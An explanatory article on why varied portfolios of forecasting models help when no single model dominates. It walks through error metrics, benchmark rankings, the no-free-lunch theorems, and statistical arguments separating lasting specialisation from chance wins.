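# Why diverse model portfolios help when no single forecasting model dominates across datasets

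## Forecasting models, ensembles and the argument for variety

Time series forecasting uses a quantity's past values to predict its future ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or next month's hospital admissions. Researchers have proposed many models, and each does well on some data and badly on other data. Forecasters therefore often combine the forecasts of several models into one, called an ensemble. The candidate models for an ensemble make up its portfolio.

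A portfolio can include only the models with the best average accuracy across many datasets, or it can include a varied set, some with mediocre averages. The argument for variety is that a model can be poor on average and still be the best available for some particular dataset. In *AutoGluon-TimeSeries*, the paper that introduced the forecasting library of that name, Shchur, Turkmen and colleagues (2023) chose variety, preferring to add another kind of model rather than tune the settings of one already included.

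### Series, datasets and windows

Suppose a shop records how many units of bread, umbrellas and ice cream it sells each day for 200 days. The 200 numbers for bread form one series. The three series together form a dataset, which the shop forecasts as a single task. If the shop orders stock weekly, it needs forecasts for the next seven days, so the horizon, usually written H, is seven.

The shop cannot score a model on days that have not happened yet, so it holds back some of the past. It trains each model on days 1 to 193, forecasts days 194 to 200 and compares the forecasts with the recorded sales. Those last seven days are a validation window. A single week may contain a holiday or a heatwave, which is a reason to use several windows. With five, the shop trains each model only on the days before the window it forecasts. It first trains on days 1 to 165 and forecasts days 166 to 172, then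 trains on days 1 to 172 and forecasts days 173 to 179, and so on up to day 200.

Researchers who compare methods hold back one more stretch of data, the test set, and use it only for the final scores. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) follows this scheme with five validation windows on 50 datasets containing about 90,000 series. The study includes only series at least eight forecast horizons long. The test set and validation windows take up six horizons, which leaves the shortest series only two for the earliest round of training.

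### What the main families of model assume

The classical statistical models fit a few parameters to each series separately. Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink geometrically as the values get older. In its simplest form, which MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* sets out, the forecast for the next day is the current level

$$\ell_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1},$$

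where $x_t$ is today's value and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$, today's sales carry a weight of 0.3, yesterday's 0.21 and the day before's about 0.15. Extensions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models work on the changes between successive values if the series drifts, and predict the next change as a linear combination of recent changes and recent forecast errors. The Theta method splits a series into a straight trend line and a second line that exaggerates the short-run bends, extends both and averages them. All of these models assume that a series' own past contains what matters and that its pattern will continue in much the same form. They need little data, but a model of bread sales can take nothing from the umbrella series.

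Forecasters usually train gradient-boosted trees on the whole dataset, often with LightGBM or XGBoost. The model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The forecaster rewrites the series as a table with one row per product and day, and columns for yesterday's sales, sales a week ago, the weekday, the price and whether a promotion was running. The trees then predict the sales column from the others, either one day at a time or for all seven days directly. This approach assumes that similar rows lead to similar sales, whichever product they come from. Trees handle thresholds and interactions well, such as a discount that affects sales only at weekends. But they predict by averaging past outcomes, so they cannot follow a rising trend beyond the range of their training data unless the forecaster transforms the data first.

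Neural networks can also train across a dataset, with less work on the columns. PatchTST, for example, is a transformer, a network that weights parts of its input according to how they relate to other parts. It cuts each series into short runs of consecutive values and compares the runs, using the same parameters for every series. Such networks need a dataset large and coherent enough to estimate many parameters, and their extra flexibility does not always improve forecasts. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) describe how DLinear, which applies one linear map to the trend and another to the seasonal part, matched or beat several early transformers on the benchmarks used to compare them.

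Developers train foundation models, also called pretrained models, in advance on a large, mixed collection of series. A user then supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast with no further training. Chronos rescales the values, sorts them into numbered bins and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word, while TimesFM works on runs of consecutive values. This approach relies on patterns from the training collection recurring in the new data, and on average that assumption has held up well. Chen and Wang took a snapshot of the GIFT-Eval benchmark in July 2026, covering 97 tasks. Lower scores are better, and repeating last season's values scores 1. Chronos-2 scored 0.485 and TimesFM-2.5 scored 0.490, against 0.816 for the best neural network on their list that trains on each dataset and 0.912 for an automatic ARIMA. The top-ranked system keeps changing,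 and *TimeRSI* (2026) presents a system for deploying pretrained models that ranks first on all four metrics of fev-bench, another large benchmark. The large gaps between pretrained and older models raise the question of whether the older families still belong in a portfolio.

### Measuring error on one dataset

An error of five units is large for umbrellas and small for bread, so forecasters need a measure that does not depend on scale. The usual one for single-number forecasts is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. For one series with T past values and seasonal period m (seven for daily sales with a weekly rhythm), it is

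$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{a}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|.$$

Here $y$ is the true value, $\hat y$ is the forecast, and $a$ is the average past error of the seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same weekday a week earlier. If the seasonal-naive forecast has missed bread sales by an average of four loaves a day, and a model misses by an average of three a day over the coming week, the model's MASE for bread is 0.75. If the model also scores 1.20 on umbrellas and 0.75 on ice cream, its MASE on the dataset is the average of the three scores, 0.90.

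Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler introduced MASE in 2006, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. An older method divided each error by a benchmark's error at the same moment. When the benchmark happens to be almost exactly right, the ratio becomes enormous, and in their analysis such ratios have infinite variance. MASE avoids most of this trouble by dividing by the benchmark's average error over the whole history. But a product that almost never sells has a seasonal-naive error near zero, so MASE breaks down there too.

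Many users want a range as well as a single number. A quantile forecast at level 0.9 is a value that sales should stay below nine times in ten. The scaled quantile loss, or SQL, scores a set Q of such levels, commonly 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9:

$$\text{SQL} = \frac{1}{H\,|Q|\,a}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q\in Q} 2\max\{\,q\,(y_{T+h}-\hat y^{\,q}_{T+h}),\ (1-q)(\hat y^{\,q}_{T+h}-y_{T+h})\,\}.$$

If a shop's 0.9 quantile forecast is 50 loaves and it sells 55, the loss before scaling is 2 × 0.9 × 5 = 9. If it sells 45, the loss is 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1. The larger penalty for forecasting too low pushes the forecast up to a level that sales seldom exceed. At level 0.5, the two penalties are equal and SQL reduces to MASE.

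### Summarising many datasets

A benchmark yields one error per model per dataset, and its makers must boil these down to a ranking. Four summaries are common:

- The average rank orders the models on each dataset, from 1 for the most accurate, and averages those positions.
- The number of datasets won counts first places only.
- The geometric mean of relative error divides a model's error on each dataset by a baseline's error there, multiplies the D ratios together and takes the D-th root.
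- Elo, borrowed from chess, gives each model a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three comparisons in four.

The geometric mean suits error ratios because halving the error on one dataset and doubling it on another cancel out, whereas the ordinary average of ½ and 2 is 1.25. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) reports one minus the geometric mean as a "skill score", along with each model's average win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it wins. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the same two measures.

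The summaries can disagree. The table gives invented relative errors for three models on three datasets, with model B's Elo fixed at 1000.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Dataset 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Dataset 3 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Datasets won | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Geometric mean (lower is better) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
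| Elo | 919 | 1000 | 1081 |

B is better than A by average rank and Elo, since it beats A on two of the three datasets, but A is better by datasets won and geometric mean. A has the best geometric mean of the three models despite having the worst average rank, because its one win is so large. If its error on dataset 1 were 0.75 instead of 0.50, its geometric mean would rise to 0.94, the worst in the table, while every model's ranks and wins would stay the same.

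Average rank and Elo agree here because, as Shchur and colleagues prove, average rank, average win rate and Elo always put models in the same order when every model runs on every task. Reporting all three therefore gives only one piece of evidence about the order, so it helps to check the geometric mean as well. On the 100 tasks in fev-bench, measured by SQL, the pretrained model FlowState has a higher win rate than another, TabPFN-TS (73.3% against 69.7%), but a lower skill score, which is based on the geometric mean (39.9% against 41.5%). This is probably because TabPFN-TS can use information known in advance, such as planned promotions, and gains a lot on tasks that supply it.

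Two details of benchmark scoring matter when evaluating a specialist model. First, the number of datasets a model wins depends on which other models are included. If a near-copy of model C is added, the two will split C's wins. Second, benchmark makers cap extreme error ratios before taking the geometric mean. Bosch and colleagues set the cap at 5, so a method with twenty times the baseline's error on a dataset is scored as if it had five times.

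### Selecting one model or combining several

With scores from the validation windows in hand, a forecaster can do one of two things. Model selection uses only the candidate with the lowest validation error. Ideally that would be the hindsight best, the model with the lowest error on the test set, but nobody knows which model that is until afterwards. The alternative is to combine the forecasts of several base models, the models that work directly from the data. Most combinations are weighted averages,

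$$\hat y = \sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k\,\hat y_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k = 1,$$

where M is the number of base models. The rule that turns their forecasts into one is the combiner. It can be as simple as equal weights. A trained combiner, or stacker, sets the weights from the base models' forecasts on the validation windows, and some stackers replace the weighted average with a more flexible function.

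Suppose one model forecasts that a bakery will sell 40 loaves tomorrow, another forecasts 50, and the bakery sells 46. The models miss by six and four, but their average, 45, misses by only one. Had the forecasts been 50 and 54, the average would have missed by six and the better model by four. Averaging helps most when the models' errors fall on opposite sides of the true value. This is why diversity, meaning how much the models' forecasts and therefore their errors differ, matters as well as each model's accuracy.

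In a comparison of eight methods on 50 datasets, Bosch and colleagues found that model selection had the lowest SQL on nine datasets. Greedy ensemble selection, which builds a weighted average by repeatedly adding whichever model helps most on the validation data, had the lowest on four. The greedy ensemble was well ahead on every other summary, with an average rank of 3.92 against 5.43, an Elo of 1191 against 1049, and a geometric mean error, relative to the plain median of all the base forecasts, of 0.952 against 1.001. This is probably because selection relies on a single model, so it does very well when the choice is right but has no other forecasts to offset the error when it is wrong.

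### The argument in four premises

The case for a varied portfolio runs as follows.

1. No candidate is the most accurate on every dataset.
2. Some of the differences in accuracy persist into the future.
3. A combiner can find those differences in the validation data, or hedge them by spreading weight over several models.
4. The gain in accuracy exceeds the cost of carrying more candidates.

If all four premises hold, an ensemble should draw on a varied set of models and not just on the few with the best averages. Forecasting papers usually cite premise 1, but it does not establish this conclusion by itself. If ten models of exactly equal skill were scored on 50 datasets, with some luck in every score, each would win about five. No model would be best everywhere, but past wins would not help in choosing a model for the next dataset. Combining the models might still help if their errors cancelled,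 but none would be a specialist, meaning a model with a lasting advantage on some kind of data. Such specialists exist only if premise 2 is true.

A specialist model must also receive enough weight to improve the combined forecast. A model may be excellent during promotions, but if the validation windows contain no promotion, they provide no basis for a stacker to give it weight. Equal weighting would keep the model in, but in a portfolio of eleven, the number Bosch and colleagues used, it would get only 9% of the weight even on the dataset where it is far ahead. Their experiments also include a combiner made of gradient-boosted trees that did poorly alone but often received weight in a larger ensemble, which is some evidence that finding a specialist is possible.

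Premise 4 is the easiest to forget, partly because forecasting competitions, where combinations have a strong record, mostly reward accuracy rather than efficiency. In Shchur and colleagues' fev-bench results, the median running time per 100 series was 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2 and 829 seconds for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that trains afresh on each dataset. The hardware differed, so the ratio is rough. Either time is trivial for the shop with three products. But the largest retail dataset in the benchmark has 30,490 series, and if running time grew in proportion, one round of forecasts would take about four minutes with Chronos-2 and about 70 hours with the Temporal Fusion Transformer.

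## What it means that no forecasting model dominates

A model dominates a portfolio if it is at least as accurate as every rival on every dataset. If $e_{k,d}$ is the error of model $k$ on dataset $d$, then model $k$ dominates when

$$e_{k,d} \le e_{j,d} \quad \text{for every rival } j \text{ and every dataset } d.$$

Few models could meet this standard for dominance. A model that is the most accurate on 99 datasets but a close second on the hundredth does not dominate. Premise 1, that no candidate is the most accurate on every dataset, is therefore a modest claim, and people often confuse it with stronger ones.

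### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that no forecasting model is best may mean that no model wins on every dataset, that no model has the best average, or that all models are equally good. The case for a varied portfolio needs only the first claim. In the invented table of relative errors above, the three models are not equally good, and model A has the best geometric mean, but A does worse than both other models on two of the three datasets. A forecaster who had to pick one model for everything might reasonably pick A, but would do better with C on those two datasets.

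Real results can show the same pattern. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) compared forecasting models on energy data, ranking them on each of 54 series and using a Friedman test to check whether their average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. The test rejected equal performance (p = 2.3 × 10⁻³¹). Chronos-2, supplied with covariates (extra inputs such as weather), had the best average rank. A follow-up test grouped models whose ranks were not significantly different. These groups could overlap, and Chronos-2 was the only model that belonged to the top group and no other. But its average rank was 3.63, while a model that came first on all 54 series would have had an average rank of 1.

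How far a portfolio is from dominance can also be measured. Let $k^*$ be the model with the lowest average error over D datasets. Its distance from the hindsight best is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(e_{k^*,d} - \min_j e_{j,d}\right).$$

The gap is the most that switching between single models could gain, and it is zero only if $k^*$ dominates. It can be tiny even when premise 1 is true, for instance if $k^*$ loses often but always by a small margin.

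### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Writers sometimes support premise 1 by citing the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The theorems concern algorithms that search for a high or low value of an unknown function by trying one input at a time, never the same input twice. Let $d^y_m$ be the list of values an algorithm has found after m steps. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, Wolpert and Macready proved that

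$$\sum_f P(d^y_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d^y_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every possible function f. Averaged over all functions, then, both algorithms are equally likely to find any given list of values, and any score based on those values comes out the same. Wolpert had proved related results for learning from data in 1996.

A small forecasting example works the same way. Suppose a shop records only whether sales rose or fell each day, and a rule must forecast the fourth day from the first three. There are 16 possible four-day sequences. Each of the eight possible three-day histories begins two of them, one ending in a rise and one in a fall. Whatever the rule forecasts after that history, it is right for one of the two and wrong for the other. Every rule therefore gets exactly 8 of the 16 right, including a perverse rule that always forecasts the opposite of what a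 sensible one would. (The exact equality depends on scoring forecasts as right or wrong. If the size of the error counts, a forecast in the middle of the range is safer than one at the edge, even on pure noise.)

Over all 16 sequences, no rule can dominate a different one, because it can gain on some sequences only by losing on others. But real data are not a uniform draw from all possible sequences. Among all rise-and-fall sequences of 98 days, the share that repeats one seven-day pattern throughout is $2^7/2^{98}$, or less than one in $10^{27}$. Nearly all the others look like coin flips. Shops have weekly rhythms because their customers do, so the sequences that forecasters meet come from a tiny, unusual subset. Within that subset, one rule may well dominate. For example, if every series repeated its weekly pattern exactly, the rule "repeat last week" would never be wrong.

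In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of functions exactly when shuffling the values of any function in the set always gives another function in the set. Sales records don't meet this condition, because shuffling the days destroys the weekly pattern.

Benchmark results also rule out a uniform draw. If the tasks in fev-bench were drawn uniformly, the past would contain no information about the future and no method could learn from it. But Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) reported in *Chronos-2* that their model's typical error on fev-bench was about half that of the seasonal-naive forecast, while repeating the last value was about 45% worse than seasonal naive. The theorems therefore don't establish whether premise 1 holds for real data, which only measurements can determine.

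### Ten methods on thirty datasets

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, asked how much training data a classical method needs before it overtakes a pretrained model. They used 30 public datasets, ranging in length from 44 quarterly values to 527,040 readings taken every minute at wind farms. Their four classical methods were a seasonal-naive forecast, exponential smoothing with automatic settings (ETS), automatic ARIMA and XGBoost. Their six pretrained models were two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, three sizes of Moirai, and Lag-Llama.

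They split each series into a training part (the first 60%), a middle part used only as recent history (20%) and a test part (20%) with up to five forecast windows. They trained the classical methods on the latest 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training part. They ran the pretrained models as supplied, and also fine-tuned five of them (trained them further on each dataset) in two ways at each of the six sizes. This gives 24 classical, 6 pretrained and 60 fine-tuned configurations, or 8,100 runs across 30 datasets and three random seeds.

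The table gives the results at full training size without fine-tuning. The last column counts wins among all ten methods, based on the study's results for each dataset.

| Method | Mean MASE | Datasets won within its own group | Datasets won among all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt Small | 0.88 | 8 | 4 |
| Chronos-Bolt Base | 0.90 | 12 | 9 |
| Moirai Large | 1.04 | 4 | 2 |
| Moirai Base | 1.08 | 4 | 2 |
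| Moirai Small | 1.24 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.41 | 7 | 4 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.53 | 0 | 0 |
| ARIMA | 1.64 | 11 | 5 |
| ETS | 1.71 | 6 | 3 |
| XGBoost | 2.43 | 6 | 0 |

No method dominates, and eight of the ten are the best in hindsight on at least one dataset. ARIMA ranks only eighth by mean error, but it wins more datasets than any method except Chronos-Bolt Base. XGBoost has the worst mean error but is still the best classical method on six datasets. A few datasets with very large errors largely determine these means, which is why Jerome and Simon recommend ranking by wins. Similarly, in Ansari and colleagues' fev-bench results, an automatic ETS had a typical error 27% higher than the seasonal-naive forecast, yet it won 29.1% of its comparisons with other models, against 14.5% for seasonal naive.

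Choosing the best model for each dataset with hindsight would improve fairly substantially on using the best single model everywhere. Chronos-Bolt Small, the best single model here, has a mean MASE of 0.88. Choosing among the six pretrained models would lower this to about 0.83, and choosing among all ten models to about 0.74. The four classical methods therefore add more than the other five pretrained models do, despite their poor averages. However, over half of the drop from 0.83 to 0.74 comes from one dataset, M3-Monthly, where ARIMA scored 0.602 and the best pretrained model 2.061. That dataset is a single series of 83 months, and its test part fits only one forecast window, so the difference could easily be chance.

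Whether pretrained or classical models do better also depends on the amount of training data. On 16 of the 30 datasets, the best pretrained model beat every classical method at every training size the study could test. On six, a classical method was ahead with at most 5% of the training data and stayed ahead as the data increased. On the remaining eight, a classical method needed at least 20% of the data to get ahead, and on two of those the pretrained model led again when all the data was used. Fine-tuning seldom helped much. The lighter of the two kinds reduced the error by a median of 0.6%, but it increased the error by more than 5% on 11 datasets and reduced it by more than 5% on only three.

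### Why XGBoost did so badly on average

The six datasets on which XGBoost led the classical methods were Australian electricity demand, pedestrian counts, air quality, one set of transformer readings, sunspot numbers and daily values from the NN5 forecasting competition. All but the last are long, with about 11,000 to 231,000 observations, and most are hourly or half-hourly. Long series give XGBoost's trees many examples to learn from, and quantities such as pedestrian counts mostly stay within the range of past values.

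Decision trees fail when a series leaves the range of its training data. A tree sorts inputs into groups using thresholds, such as "were yesterday's sales above 150?", and predicts the same constant for every input in a group. All the thresholds lie within the training range, so an input larger than any seen in training is grouped with the largest training values and gets much the same forecast.

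Suppose daily bread sales rise by one loaf a day, from 101 on day 1 to 200 on day 100. Under the study's split, XGBoost trains on days 1 to 60, when sales never exceed 160, and the test period starts on day 81. Sales on days 81 to 87 are 181 to 187, but XGBoost forecasts about 160 and misses by an average of 24 loaves. The seasonal-naive forecast repeats the previous week and misses by seven. Its average error in the training data is also seven, so its MASE is 1.0 and that of XGBoost is about 3.4. A few series like this are enough to badly distort a model's mean score.

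The standard remedy is differencing, which here means training the trees to predict the daily change. The change is always one loaf, well within the range of the training data, and adding the predicted changes to the latest value reproduces the trend. Jerome and Simon did not difference the data for XGBoost or tune any of the classical methods, and they say doing so might let XGBoost overtake the pretrained models earlier on some datasets. The 2.43 is therefore partly a result of the implementation, not a general measure of how well boosted trees forecast.

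Some of XGBoost's wins may have the same cause. To save time, the study fitted ETS and ARIMA on at most the latest 200 training values and capped their seasonal cycle at 24 steps. A daily cycle in half-hourly data is 48 steps long, and 200 hourly values cover just over eight days, too few to learn how weekdays differ from weekends. XGBoost trained on all the training data, and for hourly data it also had the day of the week as an input. It beat ETS and ARIMA mostly on long, high-frequency series, where these caps matter most.

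Jerome and Simon also reduced each collection of many series to a single series. For most collections, they took up to 50 series, trimmed them to a common length, put them on a common scale and averaged them. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual products or hospitals, and it leaves a tree model only one series to learn from when it could have learned across thousands. The model that forecasts the averaged series best may therefore not be the best one for the full collection, which is what a business would have to forecast.

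### Predicting which family will win

When the best model differs between datasets, forecasters would like to predict it from simple properties of the data. Jerome and Simon tried this with four properties that are quick to compute: the length of the training data, the strength of the seasonal pattern, the noise level, and the average correlation between values up to 50 steps apart. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether classical methods would catch up with the pretrained models early, late or never. They tested it on each dataset in turn after training it on the other 29.

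The forest was right 40.0% of the time, while always guessing "never", the most common category, would have been right 53.3% of the time. The forest identified none of the six early cases and only two of the eight late ones. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists, because with 30 datasets the forest had only 29 examples from which to learn three categories. Still, the study's data don't support a general rule.

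Jerome and Simon did find one narrower rule. On datasets with fewer than 700 training values and at least a slight seasonal pattern, pretrained models were the only sensible choice while less than 20% of the history was available, because the classical methods either performed worse or had too little data to fit. With the full history, classical methods overtook them on some of these datasets too. For everything else, Jerome and Simon recommend comparing the models on part of the data first.

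### Current benchmarks

In 2021, Rakshitha Godahewa, Christoph Bergmeir and colleagues released the Monash archive, an early broad collection of public forecasting datasets with published baseline results. Different methods led on different datasets there too, but the archive predates today's pretrained models. The main broad benchmarks now are GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, each with about 100 tasks. A task is a dataset at a particular frequency and forecast horizon, so one dataset can supply several tasks.

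Average ranks are enough to test for dominance on these benchmarks. Exact ties aside, a dominating model would have an average rank of 1, so if the best average rank in the table is above 1, no model dominates. Ansari and colleagues give a formula that converts an average win rate W among N models into an average rank R:

$$R = 1 + (1 - W)(N - 1).$$

In results from October 2025, Chronos-2 had the highest win rate on both fev-bench and GIFT-Eval. Its win rate was 90.7% among 15 models on fev-bench, which gives an average rank of about 2.3, and 81.9% among 13 models on GIFT-Eval, which gives an average rank of about 3.2. The leader on TIME in mid-2026 was the largest of five models trained with the same recipe in *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026). Its average rank was 3.43 on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the quality of the whole forecast distribution,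 and 3.54 on the mean absolute scaled error (MASE).

The largest Toto 2.0 model's average rank of 3.43 may overstate the variety of winners, because the four smaller Toto 2.0 models were in the same table and might have been the ones finishing ahead of it. But Chronos-2, an outside model with an average rank of 4.03, must also have finished ahead of it on some tasks. If Chronos-2 had finished behind it on every task, their average ranks would differ by at least 1, but they differ by only 0.60.

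The leading model on these benchmarks has since changed. In October, *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) reported that its largest model had the best average score on all three benchmarks, on both error measures used for each. It also reported that the model beat each selected rival on a majority of tasks.

The next month's results show how often a lower-placed model can win. *TAFSUT* (Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that came eighth among 24 openly released models on fev-bench. It still had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3, one of the stronger models in the table, on 36% of the tasks and a lower SQL on 31%. It beat Chronos-2, the leader a year earlier, on 65% of tasks by MASE and 56% by SQL, so the older model was still more accurate on roughly 35% to 44% of tasks.

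Such reversals are unsurprising when averages are so close. In *t0* (2026), t0-beta ranks third on GIFT-Eval, ahead of the largest Toto 2.0 model by 0.45% in CRPS. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compares a new model with Chronos-2 on the same benchmark and finds that the ratio of their average MASE is 1.013 (95% confidence interval 0.987 to 1.041). The interval includes 1, so the data cannot establish which of the two is better on average. Some of the reversals between models this close will be due to chance.

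Some changes in ranking have a visible cause. In Ansari and colleagues' fev-bench results, TabPFN-TS was eighth of 15 by win rate overall, but second on the 42 tasks with covariates, which most of the other models could not use. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) breaks scores down by eight structural features of the series. On the short-horizon part of GIFT-Eval, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error for six of the eight features, and Toto 2.0 led on the other two by less than 1%. The differences can be larger at medium horizons. For one feature, Chronos-2 had an error of 0.608 relative to seasonal naive, compared with 0.710 for TimesFM-3.

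The winner also depends on how errors are measured. Among the 32 entries with GIFT-Eval scores in Petralia and colleagues' table, Falcon-2.0 is fourth by MASE and 21st by CRPS, so its single-number forecasts are among the best but its forecast ranges are mediocre. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) ranks 12 models at four horizons by three measures, and four models share first place across the 12 rankings. At a horizon of 24 steps, one model is last by root mean squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, but second by both percentage error and CRPS, probably because it was accurate most of the time and occasionally badly wrong.

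The benchmarks are less reliable on whether classical methods still win anywhere, because pretrained models may have been trained on the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a count in which only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models had never appeared in any model's training collection. TIME uses new datasets for this reason and, as Khwaja and colleagues note, avoids widely used ones such as ETTh1, Electricity, Traffic and Weather. All four are among Jerome and Simon's 30 datasets, and pretrained models won on three of the four.

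Chen and Wang point out that when a statistical model exceeds GIFT-Eval's time limit, the benchmark substitutes the seasonal-naive result. The archived results do not show where this happened, so some of the losses listed for ARIMA may come from seasonal-naive forecasts.

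## Whether a win shows specialisation or chance

Every test score includes some luck, because a model may happen to be tested on a week that suits it. Even if one model were truly better on every dataset, a weaker one would still come first on some of them by chance, and its wins would look much like specialisation. This is the main objection to the premise that some differences in accuracy persist (premise 2).

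### A better model can lose often

Suppose model A has a lower expected error than model B on every dataset. Suppose also that B's measured error minus A's is normally distributed across datasets, with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.10. B wins when this difference is negative, which means it is more than half a standard deviation below the mean. This happens on about 31% of datasets.

Now suppose a researcher looks back at the results and picks the winner on each dataset. Compared with always using A, this appears to reduce the average error by

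$$E[\max(0,-d)] = \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \mu\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) = 0.10 \times 0.352 - 0.05 \times 0.309 \approx 0.020,$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Put more simply, B wins 31% of the time by an average of 0.064, and 0.31 × 0.064 is about 0.020.

If A's expected lead is 0.05 on every dataset, all the variation in d is noise. No rule can achieve that gain, because a forecaster has to choose before the test and each choice of B adds 0.05 to the expected error. Choosing the model that wins on an equally noisy validation window would select B on 31% of datasets and make the average error about 0.015 higher than always using A.

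Picking the best model in hindsight exaggerates how good it is, and the exaggeration grows with the number of candidates. If six models are equally good and their errors on a dataset vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.10, the one with the lowest error will look, on average, 0.127 better than it really is. With eleven models, the figure rises to 0.159. This bias must account for some of the drop from 0.88 to 0.74 that hindsight selection gave on Jerome and Simon's 30 datasets, but it is hard to say how much.

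### When part of the difference lasts

A more realistic case includes both noise and specialisation. Suppose the lasting part of the difference still has a mean of 0.05 but varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the validation and test scores each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. Since 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.10², the differences in a single round of scores have the same distribution as before. But B is now truly better on about 20% of datasets, and a forecaster who knew which ones could gain 0.007 on average by using B for them.

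The forecaster sees only the validation difference, v. The lasting part makes up 0.06²/0.10² = 36% of its variance, so the expected difference t in the test is

$$E[t \mid v] = 0.05 + 0.36\,(v - 0.05).$$

This formula shrinks the validation result towards the overall average. A forecaster who ignores it and picks the validation winner will choose B on 31% of datasets. B wins validation on those datasets by an average of 0.064, so v averages −0.064 and the expected test difference is 0.05 + 0.36 × (−0.114), or about +0.009. Even on the datasets where B won validation, it is still expected to do worse than A on the test data. Averaged over all datasets, picking the validation winner does worse than always using A by 0.31 × 0.009, or about 0.003.

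A better rule is to pick B only when its shrunken expected difference is negative. The difference is zero at v = −0.089, so B has to win validation by more than 0.089, which happens on about 8% of datasets. On those datasets, B's expected test advantage averages 0.016, so the rule gains 0.08 × 0.016, or about 0.001, averaged over all datasets.

Averaging five independent validation windows cuts the noise from 0.08 to 0.08/√5, about 0.036, and raises the lasting share of the variance from 36% to 74%. The table compares the rules under one window and under five.

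| Rule | B used, one window | Gain over A, one window | B used, five windows | Gain over A, five windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the validation winner | 31% | −0.003 | 24% | 0.004 |
| Pick B if its shrunken difference is negative | 8% | 0.001 | 17% | 0.005 |
| Know the lasting difference exactly | 20% | 0.007 | 20% | 0.007 |
| Pick the test winner in hindsight | 31% | 0.020 | 31% | 0.020 |

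Real windows would help less than this because neighbouring weeks share weather, holidays and customers, so their noise is not independent. The shrinkage rule also needs estimates of the mean difference and the lasting share, which can only come from other datasets or repeated windows.

The same problem arises when a forecaster switches models over time. Zhu and Timmermann, in *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models*, derive conditions under which switching improves accuracy. They find that an indicator's usefulness for choosing the next model depends on its strength and on the accuracy of the models' predictors.

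### Choosing the best model at every time step

Hindsight selection looks even better when the choice is made more often. *SYNAPSE* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied six pretrained models on the GIFT-Eval benchmark: Toto, Sundial and four versions of Moirai. Its hindsight selector used the actual outcomes to pick the model with the best forecast distribution at every time step. The selector beat each of the six models by a wide margin. It switched models on 14% of steps for economic and financial data, about half of the steps for web and cloud data, and 58% for short-horizon transport data. It often chose even Moirai-small, the worst of the six on average.

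Das and colleagues take this as evidence that models have complementary skills that change from step to step. But chance alone can cause frequent switching. Suppose a bakery sells either 45 or 55 loaves each day, with equal probability and no pattern. One model always forecasts 45 and another always forecasts 55. Each is right half of the time and misses by ten otherwise, for an average error of five. Choosing the better model each day after sales are known gives an error of zero and switches models on half of the days. Yet neither model has any skill that the other lacks, and no forecast made before sales are known can have an average error below five.

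How far hindsight appears to help in this example depends on how often the selector may choose:

| How often the selector chooses | Average error in loaves |
|---|---|
| Every day | 0.0 |
| Once a week | 3.4 |
| Once every four weeks | 4.3 |
| Never (one model throughout) | 5.0 |

Over longer periods the luck averages out, and the apparent gain shrinks towards its true value of zero. A bound based on choosing a model at each step is therefore much looser than one based on choosing a single model for each dataset.

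The actual method, Synapse, has no access to the outcome. It weights each of the six models by its recent accuracy and draws a mixed forecast from all of them. As it moves through the forecast period, it updates the weights using the middle of its own latest forecast in place of the true value. This adds no new information about what happened, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour the consensus over a model whose differing forecast is correct.

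Synapse had a CRPS of 0.496, about 4% better than the 0.516 of Moirai 2, the best single model. Its MASE was about 1% better, at 0.719 against 0.728. The gains were larger at long horizons, where its CRPS was 0.464 against 0.496 for the best single model. At short horizons, it tied with Moirai 2 on CRPS and was slightly worse on MASE, at 0.700 against 0.695.

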